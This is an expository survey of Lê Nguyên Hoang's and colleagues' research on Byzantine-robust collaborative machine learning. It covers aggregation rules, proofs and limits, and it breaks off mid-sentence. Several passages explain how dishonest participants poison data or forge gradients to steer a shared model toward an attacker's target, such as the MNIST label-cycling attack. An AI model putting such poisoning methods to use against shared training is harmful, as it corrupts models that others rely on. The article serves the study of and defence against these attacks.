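# Lê Nguyên Hoang's research on Byzantine-robust collaborative machine learning

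## Hoang and the problem of dishonest participants in machine learning

Byzantine-robust machine learning studies how to train a model when many parties supply the data or the computation and some of them are faulty or malicious. The parties may be hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model without handing over their records, or accounts on a social network whose activity feeds a recommendation algorithm. Nobody can check every contribution, and a party with something to gain can send false ones. The field draws on distributed computing, which has long dealt with networks where some machines fail or send false messages, and on robust statistics, which develops estimates that remain reliable despite a few extreme values.

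Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science communicator, has co-written about ten papers on the problem. According to Télécom Paris, where he has been an assistant professor since 2026, he graduated from École Polytechnique, earned his doctorate in Montréal and did postdoctoral work at MIT and at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. He then worked in science communication, entrepreneurship and associations. His YouTube channel, Science4All, has more than 220,000 subscribers according to Polytechnique Insights, and he co-founded Tournesol, a nonprofit that runs an open-source recommendation platform. His earliest papers were about voting and fair division, including when a voter can gain by lying.

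### Gradient descent and the weakness of the average

A machine learning model is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on some data, and training lowers that loss in small steps. At each step a computer takes a random batch of data and works out the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the direction in which to change each of them to reduce the error. By convention the gradient points uphill, so the update subtracts it:

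θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · G

Here θ(t) is the list of parameters at step t, G is the gradient, and η(t) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Computing gradients takes a lot of processing power, but the work is easy to divide among machines. Usually, a central machine called the parameter server holds the parameters and sends them to n participants. Each participant computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back. The server averages the n gradients, uses the result to update the parameters, and starts the next round. Averaging makes sense if every participant is honest, because the random errors in their gradients partly cancel.

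Suppose a model has one parameter and five participants. Four send honest gradients of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends −100. The average is −19.2, so the server takes a huge step in the wrong direction. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the server combines gradients using any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, one participant who knows the other gradients can make the result equal any vector. In this example, to make the average −1.0, the reverse of the honest average, the fifth participant would send 5 × (−1.0) − 4.0 = −9.0.

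A server can use another aggregation rule, meaning another formula for combining the gradients into one update. The trimmed mean handles each coordinate separately. It sorts the n submitted values from x(1), the smallest, to x(n), the largest, drops f at each end, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = [x(f+1) + … + x(n−f)] / (n − 2f)

With f = 1, the trimmed mean discards −100 and 1.1 and averages the remaining three values to get 0.97. The median is 1.0. The trimmed mean is slightly off because it discarded the honest 1.1 along with the false −100.

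For vectors there is also the geometric median, which Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, defines as the point with the smallest sum of distances to all submitted vectors z₁, …, zₙ:

geometric median = the g that minimises ‖g − z₁‖ + … + ‖g − zₙ‖

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The average minimises the sum of *squared* distances, so vectors further from it pull harder on it. Every vector pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting −1,000,000 instead of −100.

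### What "Byzantine" means

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine participant may behave in any way. It may crash, stay silent, send numbers garbled by a hardware fault, or lie on purpose and tell different recipients different things. Of the n participants, f are Byzantine and h = n − f are honest, and no honest participant knows which of the others are honest.

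The theorems also assume that a single adversary controls all f dishonest participants. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, call this adversary omniscient but not omnipotent. It knows the training algorithm, the data and the loss function, and it can coordinate the messages of the participants it controls. It cannot alter an honest participant's messages or create new identities. Ruling out fake identities is a major assumption in one of the researchers' own use cases, where the participants are social network accounts, because opening more accounts is often an attacker's easiest option. The proofs take f as given, so keeping it small requires separate measures.

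The number of Byzantine participants a system can tolerate depends partly on the network. In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time, so a missing message can be recognised as a fault. In Blanchard and colleagues' system, the server replaces a missing gradient with a zero vector. An asynchronous network has no such time limit, so a participant cannot tell whether another is slow or Byzantine. If f of the n participants are Byzantine, waiting for all n messages may take for ever, so a participant has to proceed after receiving n − f. In the worst case, the f missing messages are honest and f of those received are false. For honest messages to be in the majority, n − f must exceed 2f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1. A system of ten participants can therefore tolerate at most three Byzantine ones.

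Honest participants may also differ from one another. A children's hospital and a veterans' hospital see different patients, so their gradients will differ even if both behave perfectly. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues measure this heterogeneity by a number K, the greatest distance between the true gradients of any two honest participants at the same parameters. In a variant of the example above, the four honest gradients are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which again average 1.0, and the fifth participant sends 0. The trimmed mean is now 0.67 and the median is 0, so the model does not move at all under the median. Two honest participants also sent 0, so no filter could have picked out the attacker's value.

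### From Krum to training without a trusted server

Before Hoang joined this line of work, Blanchard and colleagues, then all at EPFL, proposed Krum, one of the first rules backed by a proof. It is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. For each submitted vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, and it keeps the vector with the lowest total. It ignores the more distant vectors because two colluding participants could otherwise defeat it. One would send a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole set, the other would send that shifted centre, and the server would pick it. In the example with −100, Krum scores each vector on its two nearest neighbours. The two gradients of 1.0 score 0.01 each, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02 each, and −100 scores over 20,000.

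The proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2 and requires the honest gradients to be precise. With n = 20 participants, of whom f = 4 are Byzantine, the paper's formula requires the true gradient to be about 9.5 times as long as the typical error of one participant's estimate. Larger batches of data reduce that error, but the gradient itself shrinks as training nears its goal, so the condition is hardest to meet near the end of training. Krum also assumes a reliable server, synchronous rounds, and honest gradients that all come from the same distribution, which excludes heterogeneity. Research on Krum continues with *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), which is about Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several of the selected vectors.

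*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), by El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Sébastien Rouault, showed that despite such guarantees, training can converge to a bad model. When there are many parameters, a large error in one of them may not make a vector unusually distant from the others. Suppose that two honest vectors differ by 0.1 in each of a million coordinates. The distance between them is 100. An attacker can then copy one of them and shift a single coordinate by 100, and the result will be no farther from the original than the other honest vector is. The paper proposes Bulyan, which first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then averages, in each coordinate, only the values nearest the median. This greatly limits how far an attacker can shift any one coordinate. Bulyan requires a larger honest majority, n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating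 two Byzantine participants takes eleven in all, whereas Krum needs seven. It still relies on a trusted server and assumes that honest participants draw on the same data distribution.

Hoang's work on this problem begins with *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019), which he and his four co-authors presented at PODC, a conference on distributed computing, in August 2020. The paper addresses dishonest servers, since whoever controls the server can write anything into the final model, however careful the aggregation rule. The standard solution is to run several copies of the server and make them agree exactly on every update, but with gradients of several hundred megabytes, this would overload the network. Exact agreement is unnecessary, however. The paper's algorithm, ByzSGD, lets the copies drift slightly apart for a number of steps and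 then pulls them together again. To do this, each server collects parameter vectors from the others and takes the median in every coordinate. Because most of the vectors each server receives come from honest servers, the median always falls within the range of honest values, and the honest servers' spread, summed over the coordinates, cannot grow in this exchange.

ByzSGD combines the participants' gradients by minimum-diameter averaging. Of all possible groups of n − f gradients, it finds the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages that group. For 20 participants, 4 of them Byzantine, the gradient need only be somewhat more than half as long as the typical error, whereas Krum requires it to be 9.5 times as long. But the number of groups to search grows rapidly, reaching 125,970 for 20 participants with 8 Byzantine ones. The paper proves that ByzSGD converges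 in asynchronous networks with up to about a third of the servers and a third of the participants Byzantine, and describes these fractions as optimal for such networks.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD on image classification with up to 20 participants and 6 servers. Without an attack, it took around 32% longer than ordinary TensorFlow, a standard training library, to reach the same accuracy, and lost around 5% in final accuracy. It tolerated one Byzantine server under each of four kinds of misbehaviour. Byzantine participants did more damage. Under an attack that shifts every coordinate of the gradient slightly, the effect became clear once they made up more than a fifth of all participants. With eight of them, accuracy fell to around 40%, compared with 67% without an attack. The researchers attributed this to honest gradients varying more than minimum-diameter averaging allows, so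 their test did not meet the conditions of their theorem. A real deployment could easily fail to meet them too.

ByzSGD still required identically distributed data and assumed that every pattern of message delivery among honest servers had some chance of occurring. That assumption is hard to justify if an adversary controls the delays. The paper listed training without any central server, and with differing data, as an open problem.

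### Hoang's later papers and who wrote them

That open problem became the subject of the next paper. The bibliography dblp has these later works by Hoang on robustness to dishonest participants, here by date of publication:

- 2021: *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (NeurIPS; first posted in 2020), on training with no server and with heterogeneous data.
- 2021: *Strategyproof Learning* (preprint), on building trustworthy datasets from what users supply.
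- 2022: *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (ICML), on misleading data as a substitute for false gradients.
- 2022: *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (preprint), on the limits of securing very large models.
- 2022: *Tournesol: Permissionless Collaborative Algorithmic Governance with Security Guarantees* (preprint), on the platform's defences.
- 2023: *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (AISTATS), on whether a participant gains by misreporting.
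- 2023: *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (ICML), on making decentralised training cheaper.
- 2024: *Robust Sparse Voting* (AISTATS), on combining the scores of voters who each rate only a few items.
- 2024: *The poison of dimensionality* (preprint), on model size as a weakness.

According to a note on the 2021 paper, its six authors are listed alphabetically, so El-Mhamdi's first place and Hoang's fifth do not indicate who did what. Krum and Bulyan are not Hoang's work. None of the 2025 and 2026 papers that ML Anthology lists for Guerraoui, Hoang's most frequent co-author, has Hoang as an author. Hoang wrote *The poison of dimensionality* alone, so its opinions can be attributed to him, whereas those in the joint papers belong to the whole group.

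When honest participants differ, a clever attacker can hide within their differences. Proofs can partly establish how much robustness is still possible, but the answer also depends on how large those differences are in real data. It is less clear whether anyone faces an adversary as strong as the Byzantine one, since many attackers can only supply bad data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question directly. The most contentious question is whether large models can be secured at all. Hoang's 2024 theorem covers only linear and logistic regression, so his case against larger systems has to extend well beyond what the theorem proves.

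## What "Collaborative Learning in the Jungle" proves

The subtitle of *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* lists the five conditions under which El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted training to work: decentralized, Byzantine, heterogeneous, asynchronous and nonconvex. "Decentralized" means that there is no server, so every participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges vectors directly with all the others. "Heterogeneous" refers to the data, and "asynchronous" means that the adversary may delay any honest message, but not forever.

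A convex loss has a single valley, so the average of two good models is also good. The loss of a neural network is nonconvex. It has many valleys, and the average of two good models from different valleys may lie on the ridge between them. A gradient computed in one valley may also be useless to a participant whose model is in another. Honest participants therefore have to keep their models close together throughout training. Earlier serverless methods such as BRIDGE and ByRDiE avoided this difficulty by assuming strongly convex losses, identically distributed data and synchronous rounds.

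### The guarantee

The participants choose a tolerance δ, as small as they like. The algorithm then guarantees two things about the honest participants' final models:

greatest distance between two honest models ≤ δ

length of the gradient of the average honest loss ≤ (1 + δ) · C · K

Strictly, these bounds apply to root mean squares over the algorithm's random choices. As before, K is the greatest distance between two honest participants' true gradients, and C is a constant that depends on the algorithm, n and f.

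This result doesn't guarantee an accurate model, because a small gradient means only that the loss is nearly flat at that point, which could be a poor local minimum or a plateau. If K is large, the gradient may not even be small. The guarantee is much stronger when all honest data come from the same distribution. K is then zero, and a simpler version of the algorithm brings the gradient below δ, so the attackers have no lasting influence on it.

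### Averaging agreement

The paper's main result is that this learning problem is equivalent to a simpler one, which involves no data and no model. In averaging agreement, each honest participant starts with a vector. Let Δ be the greatest distance between two honest vectors. For any whole number N, the honest participants must end with new vectors that satisfy

greatest distance between two new vectors ≤ Δ / 2^N

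distance between the new average and the original average ≤ C · Δ

More rounds of communication can bring the vectors arbitrarily close together, but they do not remove the error in the second line. The averaging constant C measures how far liars can shift the result. An older problem, approximate agreement, also requires every output to lie inside the region that the honest vectors enclose. With f liars and a model of d parameters, that takes more than about f(d + 2) participants, so one liar and a million parameters would require over a million participants.

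Given any procedure for averaging agreement, the paper's algorithm LEARN trains a model with it. All honest participants start from the same parameters, which they generate from a shared random seed. At step t, each of them:

1. computes a gradient at its own parameters, on a batch of its own data;
2. runs averaging agreement on the gradients, with N large enough to shrink their spread at least t-fold;
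3. updates its parameters with the resulting gradient;
4. runs averaging agreement on the parameters with N = 1, which at least halves their spread.

At the end, the shared seed picks one step at random, and everyone returns the parameters from that step.

Participants must agree on parameters as well as gradients, because the small differences left after they agree on gradients would otherwise add up over thousands of steps. Agreeing on parameters alone is not enough when their data differ, because the honest gradients would move the models apart again at every step. The proof tracks the average of the honest models, whose update differs from the true average gradient by at most about C · K. The update still points downhill as long as the true gradient is longer than this bound, so the liars can stall training only where the gradient is shorter.

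The converse reduction turns any learning algorithm into a procedure for averaging agreement. Suppose participant j holds the vector x(j). Give it the loss

L(j)(θ) = ½ ‖θ − x(j)‖²

The gradient of this loss is θ − x(j), so for any θ, two participants' gradients differ by the difference between their vectors, and K equals Δ. The gradient of the average loss is θ minus the average of the honest vectors. If a learning algorithm makes this gradient no longer than about C · K, its θ is within about C · Δ of the honest average. The constant is almost the same in both problems, so any limit on averaging agreement is also a limit on learning.

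### Two ways to reach agreement

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two procedures. One repeats minimum-diameter averaging, the rule from ByzSGD. In each round, a participant waits for n − f vectors, including its own, and adopts the average of the n − 2f vectors that have the smallest diameter as a group. A Byzantine participant's vector can be in that group only if it is within Δ of the honest vectors there, which limits how far it can shift the average.

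The procedure requires n ≥ 6f + 1. With six participants, one of them a liar, it can fail. For example, the honest values could be −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The liar sends −1.9 to the two participants at −1, and the adversary delays one of the 1s on its way to them. They receive −1.9, −1, −1, 0 and 1, discard the 1, and move only to −0.975. Similarly, the liar sends 1.9 to the participants at 1, the adversary delays one of the −1s, and they move only to 0.975. By sending values closer to −2 and 2, the liar can make progress arbitrarily slow.

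For n = 100 and f = 10, there are h = 90 honest participants, and the paper's formulas give:

error of one round = [2f · h + (h − 2f) · f] / [h(h − f)] = (1,800 + 700) / 7,200 = 0.347

ε = (n − 6f) / (n + 2f) = 40 / 120 = 1/3

reduction of the spread per round = 2ε / (1 + ε) = 1/2

Each round at least halves the spread, so it also halves the error that the next round can add. The total is at most 0.347 + 0.174 + 0.087 + …, which gives C = 0.347 / 0.5 = 0.69. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a participant with 90 vectors has about 5.7 trillion possible groups of 80 to compare. A variant mentioned in the paper takes less computation because each participant just discards the f vectors furthest from its own, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

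The other procedure combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol in which participants relay what they receive so that a dishonest participant cannot send different vectors to different recipients. After a further exchange, any two honest participants have at least n − f vectors in common. Each honest participant then takes the trimmed mean in every coordinate, and they repeat the process. This procedure requires only n ≥ 3f + 1 and little computation, but many more messages.

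It also has a larger constant. In any single coordinate, the error is at most 2f/h, or 0.22, times the honest spread in that coordinate. But one pair of participants may be furthest apart in one coordinate and a different pair in the next, so the combined spread over all coordinates can be up to 2√h times as large as Δ. Multiplying the two gives

C = (2f / h) · 2√h = 4f / √h = 40 / 9.49 = 4.2

A constant above 1 is a weak guarantee, since every honest participant's own vector already lies within Δ of the honest average. Methods that keep every coordinate within the honest range, as the trimmed mean does, cannot avoid some loss of this kind. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) proves that their lower bound is min{(n − f)/f, √d}, which is 9 for these numbers and a large model. The paper measures error on a different scale from C, so the 9 and the 4.2 are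 not directly comparable.

### Limits that no algorithm can beat

In a group of ten participants with one liar, nine report 0 and one reports 1. If the nine are honest, all honest values are equal, so Δ is 0 and the definition allows no error. The output must then be 0. If the liar is instead one of the nine, the honest values are eight 0s and a 1, so their average is 1/9 and Δ is 1. As long as the liar otherwise follows the protocol, the honest participants that hold 0 see the same messages in both cases. They must therefore output 0 again, and the participant that holds 1 has to end up close to them. The error is 1/9, so C cannot be below 1/9. With h participants reporting 0 and f reporting 1, the same argument shows that C cannot be below f/h.

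This argument needs no delayed messages, so it also applies to synchronous networks. An adversary that controls delays can double the error. Suppose seven honest participants hold 0, two hold 1, and the liar reports 0, while the adversary holds back one of the 1s. A participant that holds 0 can wait for only nine values, counting its own, and it sees eight 0s and a 1. It cannot rule out that the 1 is the lie and the missing value is another 0, so it must output 0, although the honest average is 2/9. In general, C is at least 2f/h in an asynchronous network, or 0.22 for n = 100 and f = 10.

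The constant for minimum-diameter averaging, 0.69, is about three times this bound, and the constant for the trimmed mean, 4.2, is about nineteen times the bound. As liars become a smaller share of the participants, the constant for minimum-diameter averaging approaches 3f/h, which is one and a half times the bound. By the converse reduction, the bound also holds for every asynchronous learning algorithm.

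The paper also proves that averaging agreement requires n ≥ 3f + 1, the usual asynchronous limit. For example, it is impossible with three participants if one may be a liar. Anna holds 0, Ben holds 1, and the liar tells Anna it holds 0 and Ben it holds 1, while the adversary delays the messages between Anna and Ben. Anna must output 0 because Ben might be a silent liar. Ben must output 1 for the same reason, so they never agree.

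### Cost, and a first test under attack

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested their algorithms on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The models ranged from small networks to ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters. They used seven machines to test convergence and ten to test speed, with f set to 1. Minimum-diameter averaging was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging in the version for identically distributed data. For the version that allows data to differ, the paper gives "almost the triple", which could mean nearly 3 times slower or nearly three times the 1.7. The trimmed mean with reliable broadcast was more than 10 times slower. Small models slowed down the most, because plain averaging had left much of the capacity of the network between the machines unused.

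These figures measure only how much the protection reduces performance when no machine attacks. The paper's supplement contains proofs but no runs under attack.

Hoang and five colleagues later ran such a test in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022). They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants, 3 of them Byzantine, under four known attacks. LEARN's accuracy stayed at around 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, although each participant computed about 2 million gradients, 20 times as many as under the other methods. Sixteen participants were too few for minimum-diameter averaging, which needs 19 to tolerate 3 Byzantine ones, but enough for the trimmed mean. Even so, the result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits only the gradient, and only in terms of K.

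LEARN needs many gradients because its theorem requires larger batches as training proceeds. The number of steps grows as 1/δ³ and the batch size as 1/δ², so halving δ takes about 32 times as many gradients. MoNNA, an algorithm proposed by Farhadkhani and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed. Each participant updates its model using momentum, a running average of its past gradients, which reduces the noise. It then discards the f models furthest from its own and averages the rest, much like the less demanding variant in the 2021 paper. Halving the target error then takes only about four times as many gradients. MoNNA needs 1 + f times as many gradients as ordinary distributed training, and under all four attacks it almost matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

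In return, MoNNA tolerates fewer Byzantine participants. With a single round of averaging, the proof requires n ≥ 11f. With more rounds, f can approach n/5. The experiment used a single round with 16 participants, but the theorem would have required 33, so the proof didn't cover MoNNA's success there.

### The trouble with K

The maximum in K's definition runs over all possible parameters, including ones that training would never reach. For many ordinary losses, no such maximum exists. Guerraoui co-wrote the main criticism of this assumption. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the assumption fails even for least-squares regression, which fits a line to data. In its example, the model has one parameter θ, and two honest participants hold one data point each. One has the loss ½θ², with gradient θ. The other has a constant loss of ½, with gradient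 0. The gradients differ by |θ|, which grows without limit, so K is infinite and the 2021 result guarantees nothing. MoNNA's theorem averages the differences over participants instead of taking the largest, but it also requires one bound for all parameters, so it doesn't cover this example either.

The 2021 proof uses K only at the average models that training passes through, so a bound over a limited region would be enough. But someone would have to show that attackers cannot push training out of that region.

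Allouah and colleagues replace the fixed bound with one that may grow along with the gradient of the average honest loss:

average squared deviation of honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · (length of the average gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from there. The researchers prove that no algorithm can succeed, even with a trusted server, unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). The limit is the familiar one half if B is 0, and one quarter if B² is 2.

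The experiments suggest that the older theory was too pessimistic in some cases and too optimistic in others. It gave no guarantee for least-squares regression, yet robust training worked on such a task with 3 of 10 participants Byzantine. On MNIST, where each honest participant held images of a single digit, the older theory put the limit at one half, but all four aggregation rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the participants were Byzantine. This shows that training can fail well below the predicted limit, but one quarter is not a general threshold, because real participants rarely differ that much.

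### Changing the rule, and the network

Agreement also depends on how participants combine the vectors they select. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) proved that participants may never agree if they keep the minimum-diameter selection but take the geometric median of the selected vectors instead of their average. If half of the honest participants hold one vector and half another, liars can send each half the vector it already holds, so neither half ever changes. Cambus and colleagues also propose a different procedure that does converge, and report accuracy above 78% in all their settings with one liar among ten participants.

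Both the 2021 paper and MoNNA also assume that every participant can send messages to every other one, which requires much more communication as their number grows. In gossip algorithms, each participant communicates only with its neighbours in a network. Whether training is safe then depends on where the liars are as well as how many there are, because a few of them may surround one honest participant. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) compare the weight of liars in each honest participant's neighbourhood with the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is low when that part is close to splitting into separate pieces. They prove that no guarantee is possible above a certain ratio, which for a fully connected network corresponds to the limit of one third. Their results allow participants' data to differ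 but assume synchronous communication, so they cover four of the five conditions in the 2021 subtitle.

Sparse networks remain difficult. Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, derive a robust algorithm from another formulation of the problem, but prove convergence only for averaging vectors, not for training a model. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), robust methods for sparse networks still need many links to keep the honest participants connected. The paper proposes that participants instead request models from others chosen at random. The same trade-off arises in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents and uses a measure called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours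 outside that group. A higher r makes it possible to limit the influence of more Byzantine agents, but requires a denser network.

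## Whether poisoned data is as dangerous as false gradients

All these theorems allow an attacker to send any vector. Around 2020, some researchers in federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only model updates to a server, doubted that such attackers were a practical concern. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues treated data poisoning, in which a participant trains correctly on misleading data, as a special case of false updates. They suggested that the Byzantine model may assume too powerful an attacker for data poisoning, although more participants may be able to poison data than to forge updates.

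Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, put numbers to the objection. Google trains the word predictions of its keyboard app by federated learning, and the app has about a billion installations. Papers on attacks had assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, which here would mean 250 million phones. To forge updates, an attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, or break into other people's, and then keep the malicious code in step with every change to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud. The researchers therefore put the realistic share at no more than 0.01% of participants for false updates and 0.1% for poisoned data, which requires less access. With a server that used the plain average, they measured these accuracies:

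| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data from 0.1% | False updates from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust, which overstates the results in the last column. On FEMNIST, one dishonest participant in ten thousand lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. Robust aggregation rules, including a simple cap on the length of each update, prevented most of this loss. With them, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were dishonest. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute also worked well against poisoning. Among institutions such as banks and hospitals, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. The researchers thought false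 updates unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

The study covers only attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, and it assumes that the provider has fake accounts under control. Neither restriction fits a social network's recommendation algorithm, where attackers want to promote particular content. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. An attacker there does not need to break into phones, because the accounts' activity is itself the training data.

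### From false gradients to poisoned data

The 2022 paper, which Hoang co-wrote, is a reply to this objection. It concerns personalised learning, in which every participant j has a local model θ(j) and all of them share a global model ρ. Training minimises

total loss = sum over all j of [ L(j)(θ(j)) + λ‖ρ − θ(j)‖² ]

L(j) measures how badly the local model fits participant j's data. The second term penalizes differences between the local and global models, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more data a participant has, the further their local model can move from the global model. As λ grows without limit, everyone ends up with the same model.

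The result depends on a condition that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, after "probably approximately correct". A participant who supplies enough honest data must, with high probability, get a local model as close as they like to the one they prefer, whatever data the others supply. The researchers prove that linear and logistic regression meet this condition if the loss adds up the errors on all data points. It is reasonable to want this from a personalised service, since active users would otherwise have little reason to keep contributing. But an attacker can pretend to prefer any model and supply data consistent with that preference.

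The proof converts a gradient attack into a model attack, and then into a data attack. Suppose an attacker's false gradients converge to a fixed vector and the global model also converges. Some local model would produce nearly that vector as its honest gradient, so the attacker can get the same result by holding its local model there. By the condition above, ordinary training will reach that local model if the attacker supplies enough data labelled according to it.

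In the example with five participants, suppose the four honest local models are at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and each is trained on so much data that it barely moves. The squared penalty puts the global model at the average of all five local models. To bring the global model to −1.0, the attacker needs a local model at −9.0, the same number it would have sent as a false gradient. It can produce that local model by supplying enough data that fit −9.0.

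The theorem states that a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to a given target if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. It requires:

- convex losses and a constant learning rate;
- a penalty that grows without limit as the local and global models move apart, such as the squared distance or the plain distance;
- an attack that settles down, which excludes an attacker who keeps changing its gradients;
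- no limit on how much data the attacker supplies.

The last requirement matters for the dispute because Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend such a limit. The limit would block the step from models to data, but it would also make it harder for honest participants with unusual preferences to get the model they want.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's outputs, so there is no single preferred model to recover. The theory applies only to the last layer, and only if training leaves all earlier layers fixed, because the last layer then performs a linear or logistic regression on the features they compute. The attacker must still find a real input that produces the required features. The researchers think generative networks could sometimes supply one.

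Farhadkhani and colleagues also derive two impossibility results for poisoned data. If half or more of the participants are malicious, no algorithm can keep the global model's error within any fixed multiple of the honest participants' disagreement. If fewer are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error below f/h times the greatest distance between honest participants' preferred models, which is the same bound as for averaging agreement. These results depend little on the conditions above, because the malicious participant in the argument for the f/h bound only has to start from a false value, which poisoned data can provide.

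### The test on handwritten digits

Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest participants, who had 6,000 images each. One attacker wanted a model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, up to every 9 as a 0. With the squared penalty, the attacker could achieve this either by sending false gradients or by supplying about 2,000 poisoned images, 3.3% of the number that the honest participants held.

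These images had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check would have rejected them. An attack with valid images worked as well but needed far more of them. The attacker was one of eleven participants, or about 9%, while Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic. The test shows how much damage poisoned data can do to an unprotected system, but it doesn't measure how likely such an attack is.

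The gradient attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance. The global model then settles at the geometric median of the local models instead of their average. In the example with five participants, it would stay at 1.0 despite the attacker's −9.0.

### Participants who exaggerate

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, give a more general reason to expect such protection, a known theorem that no colluding minority can move the geometric median wherever it likes. But their paper, also co-written by Hoang, is about a different weakness. On controversial questions such as which posts to remove, every participant may want to pull the result towards their own view. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. The paper measures how far a rule falls short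 of this by the smallest α for which

distance from honest result to target ≤ (1 + α) · distance from manipulated result to target

always holds, where the target is what the participant really wants. In one dimension, with an odd number of participants, α is 0. Someone who already stands above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher value. In two or more dimensions, exaggeration can pay. In an example with three participants, the honest result is up to 1.15 times as far from the target as the manipulated one, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in other configurations the factor can be as large as one likes.

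The researchers do obtain a bound for large groups whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution. It depends on Λ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the average distance to all reports, measured at the geometric median. The bound on α lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1. If opinions spread equally in all directions, Λ is 1 and lying gains nothing. If Λ is 4, the bound is between 0.25 and 3. When people disagree much more about some dimensions than about others, Λ is large and the guarantee is weak. The most effective lie moves a report towards the polarised dimensions. If everyone does this, the reports become even more polarised and the incentive to lie grows, which the researchers describe as a vicious cycle.

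Rescaling the dimensions before taking the geometric median can weaken this incentive, but finding the right scale is still an open problem. A separate median for each coordinate is harder to manipulate but can produce absurd results. If three people each want to spend a whole budget on a different item, it allots nothing to any item, whereas the geometric median gives each item a third of the budget.

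### Poisoning whole networks

The 2022 theorem left open whether poisoned data could ruin a deep network. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, showed that it can. Their attacker sees the current model and can add new images at every step, which makes it much stronger than someone who plants data on a website before training begins. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, the most effective of three attacks ruined three out of four runs on CIFAR-10, although only 1% of the data was poisoned and every poisoned image was valid. At 5%, the attack also succeeded against Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10%.

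False gradients did damage more reliably than poisoned images. At a share of 1%, all three false-gradient attacks reduced accuracy to chance under the plain average. They also did so with Adam, a common training method that rescales each update. Poisoned images did less damage with Adam. When a fifth of the data was poisoned, the model needed up to 34 passes through the training set to reach its best accuracy, instead of 4, and that accuracy was as low as 61%, instead of 67%.

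### What Byzantine defences are worth against poisoned data

Several of Hoang's co-authors returned to the dispute in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, published in 2026. Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether a defence against arbitrary gradients is excessive if attackers can only poison data. They first proved that under data poisoning, no training method based on gradients can guarantee an error, measured as excess loss, below the order of

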